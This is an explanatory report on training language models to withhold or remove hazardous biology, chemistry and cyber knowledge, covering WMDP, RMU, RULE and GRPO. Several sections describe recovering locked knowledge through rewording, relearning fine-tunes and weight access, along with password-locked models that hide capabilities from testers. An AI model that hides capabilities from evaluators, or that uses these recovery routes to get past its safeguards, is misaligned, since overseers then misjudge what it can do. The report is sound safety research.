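# Training language models by reinforcement learning to withhold hazardous knowledge, and whether that knowledge can be recovered

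## Withholding knowledge and removing it

Large language models learn from a very large body of text, some of which deals with viruses, poisons and flaws in computer systems. A model that has absorbed this material can pass it on to anyone who asks. Its developer can train it further to withhold the knowledge, usually by reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model produces its own answers and training pushes it towards the ones that score well. A more ambitious approach is to try to remove the knowledge from the model altogether. The two results look the same to a casual user, because the model does not answer in either case, but they differ when someone makes a serious attempt to recover the knowledge.

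Both efforts are called machine unlearning, which began as a response to privacy law. European law gives people a right to have a company erase their personal data, and from about 2016 researchers asked whether a company could also remove one person's data from a model already trained on it. Researchers later applied the idea to hazardous knowledge, which fits it badly because knowing how to culture a pathogen is not a separate item that can be listed, as a person's record is.

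### How a model gains knowledge

A model's knowledge is in its weights, the billions of adjustable numbers that determine its output. In pretraining, the first and by far the longest stage for most models, the model predicts each next word or word fragment in a text, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the true continuation slightly more probable. The model accumulates facts because they help it predict the text, without any separate step for storing them.

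In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024), Chang, Park and colleagues inserted invented passages, including one about a government of Mars, into the training text of partly trained versions of OLMo, a model whose developers publish its training data and intermediate states. Each time the model encountered a passage, the probability it gave to the right completion jumped, then fell as it trained on other text. Ten identical copies of a passage produced bigger jumps than ten paraphrases, but also faster forgetting, and the two ended up at about the same level. This suggests that a model retains a fact when the fact recurs often enough to offset the forgetting. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports a consistent result, also on OLMo, in which the logarithm of a fact's frequency in the training text correlated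 at 0.93 with the model's chance of recalling it.

A model learns a well-known fact through many small adjustments to its weights, prompted by many documents. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) explains that, as a result, nobody can cleanly find and delete one piece of information in the weights the way an engineer can delete a row from a database.

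### How later training changes the answers

A model fresh from pretraining, called a base model, only continues text. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It names George W. Bush and then rambles about state governors, executive orders and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops. Both models had the fact, and the further training changed how the model used it in its answer.

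That later training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, which works like pretraining except that the text now consists of example answers for the model to imitate. RL comes after it and needs no model answers. The model writes its own, and a rule or a judge gives each one a number, the reward. Researchers call the model in this role the policy, meaning that for any prompt it assigns a probability to every possible answer. Training moves probability towards answers with high reward. (One popular method, GRPO, does so by comparing several answers to the same question with their own average.)

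Unchecked, reinforcement learning can teach a model unwanted behaviour that the reward happens to favour. Lambert mentions models that repeat themselves, switch languages or produce too many special characters. Developers therefore commonly subtract a penalty from the reward, which grows as the model shifts towards answers that were unlikely under the original model, though *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists recent models trained without this penalty.

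The drift penalty limits attempts to train knowledge away, because the best possible policy under it still gives some probability to every answer the original model could give. Lambert derives this policy, which multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward divided by the penalty strength, then rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose a model asked for a certain capital city names it nine times in ten and refuses once in ten, and a refusal earns a reward of 1 while the name earns 0. With a penalty strength of 0.2, refusals rise from 10% to about 94%. With a weaker penalty of 0.1, they reach 99.96%, and the model still names the city roughly once in 2,400 answers. It also follows from the formula, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, that an answer with no probability under the original model cannot gain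 any.

Actual training only approximates this ideal, and the formula doesn't apply to a run without the penalty. Even without the penalty, though, RL tends to keep a model close to its original behaviour. Lambert reviews experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues in which the loss of old skills closely tracked how far a model had moved from its original behaviour (an R² of 0.96), and RL moved models less far than supervised fine-tuning did. This is usually an advantage, but it gives a developer who wants the model to lose knowledge reason to suspect that RL has changed the answers and left the underlying knowledge intact. That is an inference, since the experiments studied keeping skills, not erasing them.

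### Unlearning, locks and removal

Researchers use the terms in this field inconsistently, so this report defines three of them. *Unlearning* is any training meant to make a model behave as if it had never learned certain material, whether or not the material is gone. A *lock* is training that makes a model withhold knowledge or an ability it may still have. *Removal* is the stronger result, in which the knowledge is no longer in the weights. An attempt at unlearning may result in either a lock or removal.

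Most methods use two sets of examples. The forget set contains material that should disappear from the model's answers, and the retain set contains material on which the model should perform as well as before. The retain set is needed to detect damage to the model's other abilities, because a method that ruined the model entirely would still pass any test on the forget set.

Bogen and colleagues draw nearly the same distinction, between "removal" and "suppression", and attribute much of the confusion in policy debates to people who promise removal but deliver suppression. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) state bluntly in their survey, *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, that a model's refusal to answer does not show that the knowledge has been removed.

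### The retrained model as a standard

The field's ideal test of whether knowledge has been removed is to compare the unlearned model with one trained from scratch on the original data minus the forget set. If the two are indistinguishable, the forget set no longer affects the model. Training involves chance, so the same data can produce a range of slightly different models. Xu and colleagues' strict definition of exact unlearning therefore requires the unlearned models to have the same distribution as the retrained ones. Matching answers on a finite list of questions is not enough.

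Almost nobody can make this comparison, because it requires retraining the model. A single training run for a large model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026), and developers use unlearning to avoid that cost. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, finds that researchers instead use proxies such as benchmark scores. Zaradoukas, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2026) note in *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization* that outsiders generally cannot see a deployed model's training data, so they cannot remove the forget set from it.

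Even with unlimited money and full access, a developer would struggle to specify the forget set for knowledge, a difficulty that does not arise with records. Bogen and colleagues contrast a particular scientific paper on designing novel viruses, which a developer can find and drop, with the general idea of how to synthesize a toxic molecule, which a model may piece together from ordinary chemistry. A model retrained without the obvious documents might still work out the answer. Retraining therefore settles whether certain documents still influence the weights, but not whether the model can help build a weapon, which is what a developer worried about weapons wants to know.

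Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that inspecting a model's weights cannot prove that a training record has been unlearned, because different training data can lead to the same weights. A dishonest company could claim to have removed a record by presenting a training history that replaces it with others chosen to have the same effect, without changing the model. The paper concludes that only the unlearning procedure can be audited, not the finished model.

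Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, reply that such substitutes are extremely rare. They prove this for linear regression and one-layer networks and, under some regularity assumptions, for a broader class of models. A forger would need very unusual data, which an auditor could notice. This result helps an auditor who can examine the claimed training data, but neither paper helps someone who has only the finished model.

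### Exhibited, possessed and hidden capabilities

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well only when a prompt contained a password. They define two terms that are useful to someone who has to judge a model by its behaviour. A model *exhibits* a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs for the task. It *possesses* the capability if it exhibits it under some reasonable prompt, where "reasonable" excludes prompts that supply the capability themselves. For example, it is reasonable to ask the model to act as a professional translator of French, but not to paste in a French dictionary.

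A capability is *hidden* from someone when some prompt would bring it out but that person does not know the prompt. The same capability can therefore be hidden from an outside tester but not from the person who set the password that unlocks it. Under these definitions, one successful prompt shows that a model possesses a capability, but no number of failed prompts shows that it lacks one, because an untried prompt might still work. This is why testers put so much work into elicitation, which means trying to get a model to perform as well as it can.

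Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge a gap in their definition, which counts a capability only if some prompt can elicit it. A well-made lock could produce a model that refuses under every possible prompt but answers after a few minutes of retraining, and by this definition that model does not possess the capability.

### A model that will not name a capital

A harmless example is a model that answers geography questions well but replies "I don't know" when asked for the capital of Mongolia. The reply alone doesn't show why the model gave it, because a common unlearning method trains models to give exactly this reply to questions about the forget set. At least three explanations are possible, and they lead to different expectations.

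| Explanation | If the tester rewords the question | If the tester retrains the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses. It could produce the name, but training has made refusal more probable. | Some wordings slip through, such as a quiz with four options or a request for a travel story. | A few examples of answered questions about *other* capitals bring the name back quickly. |
| The model cannot retrieve the fact. A trace exists, but the question fails to reach it. | Results vary with the wording. A passage like the one the model learned from helps, and so does room to reason. | Rewarding the occasional right answer makes recall reliable, although nobody supplies the name. |
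| The fact is gone. | No wording does better than guessing. | Examples about other capitals produce a willing model with wrong answers. The name returns only if someone teaches it, as slowly as to a model that never had it. |

Language models very commonly fail to retrieve facts they have stored. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if a model could usually reproduce it when given the text that preceded it in the article, and as known only if the model could usually answer four differently framed questions about it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts, yet without reasoning first they could not recall 25–33% of them. Reasoning before the answer recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had stored but could not directly recall. Models also did worse on reversed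 questions (for example, when given the city and asked for the country), though they recognised the right answer in a list just as well.

Retraining can close the same gap. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports that rewarding a model's rare correct answers with RL turns them into reliable recall without adding new information, as long as the model sometimes produces the right answer. This is a problem for withholding knowledge through RL, because the same procedure that reduces an answer's frequency to one try in a few thousand can make it common again if the reward is reversed.

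Rewording the question and retraining the model are both imperfect tests of whether a fact has been removed or only withheld. If a developer trains a model to refuse hundreds of phrasings of a question, the model will look under rewording as if the fact were gone. Retraining distinguishes the two cases better, but its results can also mislead. In a relearning test, a tester fine-tunes the unlearned model on a little of the forget set and sees how fast the rest returns. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a small sample often brings back a large part of the forget set. But if the sample includes the sentence "Ulaanbaatar is the capital of Mongolia", the model may answer correctly afterwards because it learned the fact from the sample. The tester therefore needs to leave some facts out of the sample and test the model on those, and ideally to fine-tune a model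 that never knew them on the same sample for comparison.

A model can also infer a fact that has been removed from it. If it no longer stores the name of Mongolia's capital but still knows where the country's parliament sits, it can work out the answer. This matters little for capitals, but in chemistry it could be most of the difficulty in removing hazardous knowledge.

### Three kinds of access

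How much a lock is worth depends on what a misuser can do to the model, and here there are three main situations.

Most people can only send prompts, through an app or their own software, to a model running on the company's computers. They can reword a question as often as they like, but they cannot alter the weights, and the company can monitor and filter the traffic and close accounts. Greenblatt and colleagues' notion of possession fits this situation because it covers whatever some prompt could bring out.

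Some companies also sell a fine-tuning service. The customer uploads example answers, and the company trains a private copy of the model on them without handing over the weights. Someone who wants to misuse the model can then retrain it as well, but the company chooses the training method and can screen the examples and test the copy before letting anyone use it.

Finally, a misuser may have the model's weights. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, but those of other models would have to be stolen. Whoever has the weights can retrain the model by any method and start again from a fresh copy whenever an attempt fails. The developer cannot see this happening or recall the copies.

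## Choosing what to withhold and a benchmark that stands for it

A developer who wants a model to withhold hazardous knowledge must first specify that knowledge. In practice, this means assembling a forget set and a retain set, and much of the training's effect on the model depends on their contents.

Researchers cannot assemble a complete forget set, because a model may have learned one fact from many documents and outsiders usually cannot see its training text. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *RWKU*, describe finding every source as very difficult. Researchers therefore collect a sample of relevant documents and hope that the effect of training on it extends to what the model learned from the rest.

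The most widely used samples come from Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*. For biology they took research papers from PubMed, a public index of biomedical literature. For hacking they used a list of keywords to search GitHub, where programmers share code. A language model then rated each passage from 0 to 10 for how much practical detail it gave on offensive techniques, and they kept only those that scored 9 or higher.

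### Where useful and hazardous knowledge overlap

Li and colleagues sort knowledge into three levels. The lowest is textbook material, which a model should keep, and the highest is actual instructions for a weapon. They try to remove the middle level, which is expert knowledge that leads towards a weapon, such as how to reconstruct a virus from its genetic sequence. But people with legitimate aims need this knowledge too. Gene therapy, for example, uses viral vectors.

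Hazardous and useful knowledge overlap more in some fields than in others. Li and colleagues think a model could lose some knowledge of biology, such as the history of bioweapons programmes, without much harm to its abilities in medicine or general biology. They are less hopeful about computer security, where most knowledge is useful to both defenders and attackers.

The researchers did not try to make the model unlearn chemistry, because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the harm to its general abilities. According to TIME's *Researchers Develop New Technique to Wipe Dangerous Knowledge From AI Systems*, they judged that dangerous chemistry is much more closely intertwined with ordinary chemistry, and that it could do less damage. Their test questions partly support the first judgment, since 127 of the 408 on chemistry fall under "general knowledge" of the materials and their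 properties.

### The WMDP questions

Li and colleagues wrote the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) to measure hazardous knowledge without publishing it. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Each has four options, so random guessing scores 25% on average. One published question asks which feature of the Epstein-Barr virus researchers often exploit when they study herpesviruses.

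Academics and consultants wrote the questions, at a cost of more than $200,000. They first mapped the stages of an attack. In cybersecurity these run from gathering information about a target to keeping control of a machine after breaking in, and well over half of the cybersecurity questions concern finding a flaw and writing code to exploit it. The questions cover precursors, neighbours and components of dangerous knowledge, but not the dangerous knowledge itself. Experts flagged anything sensitive for deletion, two more experts checked every biology and chemistry question, and lawyers checked the set against US export controls.

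This makes WMDP safe to publish, but it also makes a WMDP score only indirect evidence about weapons. Li and colleagues checked the public questions against 122 biology questions that they had deleted as too sensitive. A small model, Zephyr-7B, scored about the same on both sets, before and after unlearning. This is decent evidence that the public questions track knowledge of more sensitive facts, but it doesn't show much about whether a model can guide somebody through months of laboratory work, since the private questions are also multiple-choice.

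High scores on the benchmark are now normal. *The WMDP Benchmark* reports 82.2% on biology for OpenAI's GPT-4. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) reports scores of 78% to 86% on biology and 65% to 77% on chemistry for four open-weight models. The top three in biology score 83% to 86% with overlapping margins of error, so the test does little to separate them. A high score also does not show that a model is dangerous. TIME noted that GPT-4 had scored 82% although research at the time suggested it helped would-be bioterrorists no more than the internet did. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which still uses the chemistry questions, similarly cautions that they measure knowledge relevant to chemical threats and do not test whether a model can develop or use a weapon.

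Li and colleagues argue that a low score is more informative, because a model that fails the questions probably lacks the knowledge needed to help an attacker. This argument is reasonable for a model that nobody has tampered with, but much weaker for one trained specifically to score badly, which may have the knowledge and withhold it.

### RMU

Li and colleagues also published an unlearning method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). When a model reads a text, each of its layers turns every word fragment into a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. RMU scrambles these activations when the text is hazardous and tries to leave them alone otherwise. It trains the model to minimise the following quantity, averaged over the word fragments in each set:

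loss = ‖h(forget) − c·u‖² + α · ‖h(retain) − h₀(retain)‖²

h stands for the activations at one chosen layer of the model in training, and h₀ for those of the original model. The first term pulls the activations on forget-set text towards cu, where u is a random direction fixed at the start and c is a scaling factor. Later layers then receive large, meaningless numbers that they cannot process. The second term penalises any change in these activations on retain-set text, with weight α. Only the chosen layer and the two before it need to change.

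In 2024 this clearly improved on earlier methods, which either left most of the score intact or badly damaged the model. Li and colleagues report these results for Yi-34B, an open-weight model with 34 billion weights. MMLU is a general test covering 57 subjects.

| Test | Before RMU | After RMU |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 75.3% | 30.7% |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 49.7% | 29.0% |
| MMLU, all subjects | 72.6% | 70.6% |
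| MMLU college biology | 88.9% | 84.0% |
| MMLU virology | 57.2% | 22.3% |
| MMLU computer security | 84.0% | 46.0% |

(TIME gives 76% to 31% for biology and 46% to 29% for cybersecurity. Those figures belong to CUT, the predecessor of RMU, on a first release of 4,157 questions.)

The model ended up scoring below chance on virology, a subject that medical students need, but the overall MMLU score does not show this. The retain set partly explains the loss. Li and colleagues had collected general biology papers for it, but RMU worked better with unrelated Wikipedia text, because similar text tended to teach the model the forbidden material again. Training therefore included nothing to preserve the model's knowledge of ordinary virology. Some later experiments, including those in *Forget What Comes Next* (2026), use the general biology papers instead.

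Li and colleagues saw the same spillover on harmless subjects. When they used RMU to make Zephyr-7B forget international and professional law, its score on those subjects fell from 57% to 28%, but its score on jurisprudence, which it was supposed to keep, also fell, from 71% to 37%. Making it forget physics lowered its mathematics score less, from 35% to 29%. How much other knowledge a model loses seems to depend a good deal on the subject.

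Li and colleagues also looked for hidden knowledge by training simple classifiers to read the right answer off the activations, but these did only slightly better than chance. They then ran an automated search for a string of characters that would make Yi-34B answer a dangerous question. It succeeded within 50 steps on the original model, while the RMU version still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps. However, they tested only one biology prompt and one cybersecurity prompt, and a model that had never read about viruses would not write gibberish. They suspected that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", and fine-tuning on the cybersecurity forget set brought the score back.

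### What score should perfect unlearning give?

The target score on WMDP should be above the 25% that guessing gives, because some of the questions are harmless and a model that had forgotten only dangerous things would still get those right.

Easley and Farquhar (2025), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, checked 128 of the cybersecurity questions by hand and judged that 20 did not test dangerous knowledge, including one about which command changes a file's permissions. Their model, Google's Gemma 2 9B, scored 58% on the cybersecurity questions before unlearning. If it then guessed on the 108 dangerous questions (27 right) and still scored 58% on the 20 harmless ones (11.6 right), it would score about 30% on the full 128.

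They call this estimate conservative because the harmless questions tend to be easier than the rest. If the model got all 20 right, the total would be 47 out of 128, or 37%, which is also the score their own unlearning method reached. The figure is rough, since it rests on 128 questions judged by one team, but it changes the interpretation of earlier results. The same calculation for Yi-34B gives a range of 29% to 37%, and RMU left that model at the bottom of the range. Since Yi-34B presumably knew most of the easy answers beforehand, RMU probably removed some harmless knowledge as well, which is consistent with the drop in computer security scores on MMLU.

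Another flaw in the biology questions is that a model can often guess the answer. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, found that always choosing the longest option scores 46%. They showed three language models the options without the questions and removed every item that all three guessed correctly, which left 868 of the 1,273. For a second, harder test of 1,076 questions, they had the model being tested rate how likely each answer was on its own, so that it could not compare the options.

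A model that guesses from the options may still be using knowledge of the subject. *BenchMarker* (2026), which examines multiple-choice tests in general, points out that a model may infer the question from the options and then answer it properly. But a model with no knowledge of the subject could also score far above 25% if it had a good sense of how people write tests. Yi-34B's 31% in biology after RMU is well below what the longest-answer rule achieves, which may be a sign that RMU disrupted the model's handling of multiple-choice questions altogether, rather than just leaving it without knowledge of the subject.

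The same flaw makes it harder to interpret a score that rises again after an attempt at recovery. In a small check on 28 cybersecurity questions, *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) reports that the right answer was the longest option in 52% of the questions on which an attack had raised accuracy, against 14% of the others. Some answers were also clear from the wording, such as that a setting called "max_len" sets a maximum length. In a forum post, *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, only 40–47% of the recovered WMDP answers looked genuine when its author read the models' responses. The others contradicted themselves or broke down into nonsense.

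### Harmless substitutes

Many researchers avoid hazardous material and test unlearning on harmless material instead. This lets them publish everything, but their results apply to weapons knowledge only to the extent that the harmless material resembles it.

*OpenUnlearning* (2025) describes TOFU as a set of 200 made-up authors with 20 question-and-answer pairs each. Researchers fine-tune a model on all of them and then try to make it forget some. The great advantage is that they can also fine-tune a fresh copy on only the remaining authors, which gives them the retrained model that is the ideal standard. The nearest equivalent for WMDP is to pretrain a model from scratch without the hazardous text. O'Brien and colleagues did this with models of 6.9 billion weights, but it takes far more computation than fine-tuning.

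TOFU is an imperfect stand-in for hazardous knowledge because the model learned these facts in a brief extra round of training, whereas it learned virology from many documents throughout pretraining. According to the abstract of a study listed by MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, tests on facts taught this way may make unlearning look more robust than it is. TOFU's multiple-choice questions are also easy to guess. Easley and Farquhar report that Gemma 2 9B answered well over 63% of them correctly without any training on the authors they cover. In one question about how an author uses her Chilean background in her novels, only one of the six options describes her drawing on Chile.

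**News and books.** MUSE uses BBC articles and the Harry Potter novels, and it too comes with a retrained model for comparison. *EvoMU* (2026) explains that MUSE measures whether a model can still recite the text, whether it still knows the content, and whether an outsider can tell that the text was in its training data. These measures suit copyright and privacy disputes. Recitation hardly matters for weapons, because a dangerous protocol is just as dangerous when paraphrased.

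**Real people.** RWKU tests whether a model can be made to forget 200 famous people, such as Stephen King. The model learned about them in pretraining, as it did with hazardous material. The benchmark supplies no forget or retain set, so researchers must make their own. Jin and colleagues wrote 13,131 questions about the 200 people, keeping only ones that an unmodified Llama 3 8B could answer. More than half of the questions try to draw out the answer indirectly. Another 11,379 questions cover related people and things that the model should still know. These serve as boundary questions, which resemble forbidden ones but should be answered.

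RWKU is therefore a better guide than TOFU to how hard it is to unlearn ingrained facts. But Jin and colleagues chose people because the boundary around a person is clearer than the one around hazardous knowledge, so the benchmark leaves out the hardest part of the problem. Its main measure, the forget score, can also be misleading. Balbastre, Orduña and Pérez (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability*, trained one version of a small model to refuse and another to avoid refusing. Their forget scores fell by similar amounts, 0.26 and 0.22, but the refusing version typically evaded all the new questions it was asked, while the other evaded only about a third.

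All these benchmarks also assume that what a model should forget separates cleanly from what it should keep, but in real hazardous subjects the two overlap. *FAME* (2025) describes this weakness in its review of earlier critiques.

The closest match to this problem is a skill, programming in Perl. In *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, Proud and Fram (2026) tried to remove a model's ability to write Perl, an older programming language, while sparing Python and Bash, which have much in common with it. Their other targets were geography and invented facts about film directors. They required performance on the target to stay low under every question format and every attack within a fixed budget, and damage to everything else to stay small. For Perl, the limit on damage was a drop of ten percentage points in the share of programs that worked, applied separately to Python and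 Bash.

They ran the model's programs to test whether it could write working Perl. Multiple-choice questions cannot measure this, because a model may recognize the correct description of a procedure without being able to carry it out, or the reverse. None of the methods they tried removed Perl both selectively and durably, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to remove laboratory skills. Perl is an imperfect stand-in for those skills, though, because a computer can check a Perl program in seconds, while nobody can safely check a model's advice on growing a pathogen by following it. Public code also contains a great deal of Perl, so a model may have learned it more thoroughly than any rare and dangerous technique.

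## Training a model by reinforcement learning to refuse a subject

Before researchers tried reinforcement learning, a common way to make a model unlearn something was gradient ascent. Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights to make the words of a text more probable, whereas gradient ascent adjusts them to make the correct answers in the forget set (the material to be unlearned) less probable. It doesn't specify what the model should write instead, and it has no natural stopping point, because a probability can always move closer to zero. If the training goes on too long, the model stops producing coherent text.

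Negative preference optimization (NPO) is a gentler version of gradient ascent. It multiplies the gradient by 2pᵇ / (pᵇ + p₀ᵇ), where p is the current probability of the forbidden answer, p₀ is its probability under the original model, and b is a setting. At the start, p equals p₀, so this factor is 1. With b set to 1, the factor falls to about 0.18 once the answer is a tenth as probable as it was originally. This delays the collapse, but NPO still doesn't teach the model what to write instead.

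Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *RULE*, show the results on Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta. They trained versions of it to forget Stephen King, then asked them where his family settled when he was 11. The gradient ascent version replied "Antwort", German for "answer". The NPO version kept repeating "11 years old?". SimNPO, a simplified relative of NPO, produced "CONSEQUENTIAL, MASSACHUSETT". Replies like these are useless, and they also show an attacker which subject to probe.

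Their alternative, RULE (Reinforcement UnLEarning), trains the model to refuse questions about King politely and to answer everything else as before. The reward depends only on what the model writes, so RULE is designed to teach the model to withhold what it knows about King, not to erase that knowledge.

### The warm start and the boundary questions

RULE begins with a warm start, a short round of supervised fine-tuning in which the model imitates written refusals. Zhang and colleagues had another model take generic "I don't know" replies and add the name of the person the model should refuse to discuss, so that "I'm not certain about that" became "I'm not certain about Stephen King". They paired these refusals with ordinary questions and with fill-in-the-blank sentences, which look more like the model's original training text. The warm start takes about two minutes per person on four high-end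 chips.

A model with only this training also tends to refuse similar questions about other people. The RL stage therefore adds boundary questions. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rewrites each forbidden question to ask about another well-known person, keeping the style and length. A question about King's first novel might become one about J.K. Rowling's. The two questions differ in little except the name, so a model can score well on both only if its response depends on the name.

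This trick works for celebrities because one famous author can replace another in almost any sentence. It would be much harder to use for hazardous biology. If a developer swaps a dangerous microbe for a harmless one, the answer may still help an attacker, because many laboratory methods work on both. Zhang and colleagues did not test RULE on hazardous knowledge, and they acknowledge that its dependence on synthetic boundary questions may limit how far it scales.

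### The reward

The reward r(x, y) for an answer y to a question x has two branches:

forget question: r(x, y) = α · [y is a refusal] + (1 − α) · [y contains k(x)]

boundary question: r(x, y) = β · [y is not a refusal] + (1 − β) · [ROUGE-L(y, y*) > τ]

Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. A program classifies y as a refusal if it contains a set phrase such as "don't know". k(x) is the forbidden name, here "Stephen King". y* is the original model's answer to the boundary question. ROUGE-L measures how much of the wording of two texts matches in the same order, and τ is the threshold the ROUGE-L score must exceed. The weights α and β are both 0.5, so each answer's reward is 0, 0.5 or 1.

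Applying the first branch to a question about King's first novel gives some odd results.

| Answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| "I'm not certain about Stephen King." | 1 |
| "I don't know." | 0.5 |
| "Stephen King's first novel was *Carrie*." | 0.5 |
| "It was *Carrie*." | 0 |
| "I'm not certain about Stephen King, but I think it was *Carrie*." | 1 |

Zhang and colleagues reward the model for naming the subject so that its refusals show what it is declining to discuss. But as a result, an answer that names the subject and fully reveals the hazardous knowledge gets the same reward as a plain "I don't know", and a hedged answer that reveals the knowledge gets the maximum reward.

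RULE also subtracts a penalty for drifting from the warm-started model. Measuring drift from the original model instead would pull the new model back towards answering, because the original almost never refused. The penalty's strength is only 0.01, so under the formula for the ideal policy, an answer that earns 0.5 more reward than another would have its relative odds multiplied by e⁵⁰. The RL stage for each person lasts only 20 steps, which probably does more than the penalty to keep the model close to where it started.

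### How GRPO uses the reward

Zhang and colleagues tried three RL algorithms, of which GRPO (group relative policy optimization) is the easiest to follow. The model writes a group of G answers to the same question, and each answer i receives an advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes the words of an answer more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. Clipping limits how much changing any word's probability in one round can improve the training objective.

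Suppose the model writes eight answers to a forbidden question and, for simplicity, a refusal earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0. If two of the eight answers are refusals, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each refusal then gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each of the other six answers gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58.

| Refusals out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of a refusal | Advantage of another answer |
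|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

In a group with no refusals, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. (Programs add a tiny number to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero.) If the model refuses one time in a thousand, fewer than one group in a hundred contains a refusal to reinforce. If a warm start raises the refusal rate to one in ten, 57% of groups contain one.

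Zhang and colleagues confirmed this by leaving out the warm start. The model's score on forbidden questions then fell only from 76.9 to 71.4, compared with a fall to 27.7 under the full method. RULE's actual reward may make the problem slightly worse. A response earns half a point just for including King's name, so rewards can differ even within a group of responses that all leak, and training on that group teaches the model to leak and include the name.

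They also tried replacing the warm start with an instruction to refuse, which was present while the model wrote its practice answers but absent when the weights were updated. This lowered the score to 44.2 and damaged the model's knowledge of related subjects more than the full method did.

The problem seems to get worse as models get larger. Balbastre and colleagues used GRPO to train models to answer questions about a forbidden person with useful information on the broader topic. Without a warm start on examples of such broad answers, training worked for five of ten people in a model with 0.5 billion weights, two at 1.5 billion, one at 3 billion and none at 7 billion. The larger models gave the specific answer more consistently, so they rarely produced anything else to reward. In a pilot with a simpler reward, using groups of 16 or 32 answers did not help the larger models. With a warm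 start, training worked for all ten people at every size.

A developer can also add refusals during RL. Guan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, wanted models to give up on arithmetic puzzles that were too hard for them, but found that the models never did so unprompted. They set the reward at +1 for a correct solution, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong solution. For every wrong solution, they cut off the final answer, added an apology and a summary of the attempt, and put this refusal into the training batch with its reward of 0. A group of eight failures would provide no training signal, because their rewards are identical. With eight such refusals added, the rewards have a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so each refusal gets a normalized score of +1 and each failure −1. In Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, what they call futile reasoning fell from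 65.5% to 7.0%.

### Tests on Stephen King and Harry Potter

The main test of RULE used Llama 3 8B and RWKU, the benchmark about real famous people. The forget score measures how closely the model's replies match the true answers, so a lower score is better. It averages results on fill-in-the-blank sentences, plain questions and adversarial prompts written to trick the model. A judge model scores naturalness by grading how readable, helpful and truthful the replies to forbidden questions are. The neighbour score covers related people and things the model should still know about.

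| Method | Forget score | Naturalness | Neighbour score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.9 | 70.6 | 87.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 68.4 | 40.7 | 79.8 |
| NPO | 40.3 | 34.0 | 75.1 |
| NPO with a penalty for changes on neighbours | 45.4 | 72.8 | 77.6 |
| SimNPO | 40.1 | 30.5 | 76.5 |
| RULE, warm start only | 57.1 | 73.4 | 77.4 |
| RULE with GRPO | 27.7 | 89.1 | 73.7 |
| RULE with Reinforce++ | 22.6 | 81.6 | 64.2 |

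RULE with GRPO had a forget score 12.6 points below NPO's and about 41 below gradient ascent's. It also needed much less data. Measured in word fragments, it used about 12% of the forget set and boundary questions equal to 8% of the retain set, while the older methods trained on the whole forget set. No single version of RULE achieved both of the paper's headline gains. The 17.5-point gain in forgetting came from Reinforce++, which compares each answer with the whole batch instead of its own group, and the 16.3-point gain in naturalness came from GRPO.

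The gain in naturalness is partly a result of how responses are graded. The judge is instructed to give "I don't know" the lowest mark for helpfulness and a refusal that mentions King by name the highest, and RULE rewards the model for including the name. The judge also gave "I'm not familiar with Stephen King" full marks for truthfulness, which is too high a score if the model retains knowledge of him.

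The neighbour scores are more worrying. Zhang and colleagues introduced the boundary stage because the warm start made the model refuse too much, yet the neighbour score fell by about 10 points in the warm start and by almost 4 more in the RL stage, leaving RULE below every older method in the table. The boundary questions still mattered a great deal, since the neighbour score fell to 23.6 when the researchers replaced them with material about other forget targets. One likely reason they didn't repair the damage is that they ask about other celebrities, whereas RWKU's neighbour questions are about people and things connected to the forbidden person. Teaching a model to answer questions about Rowling may do little for questions about King's collaborators.

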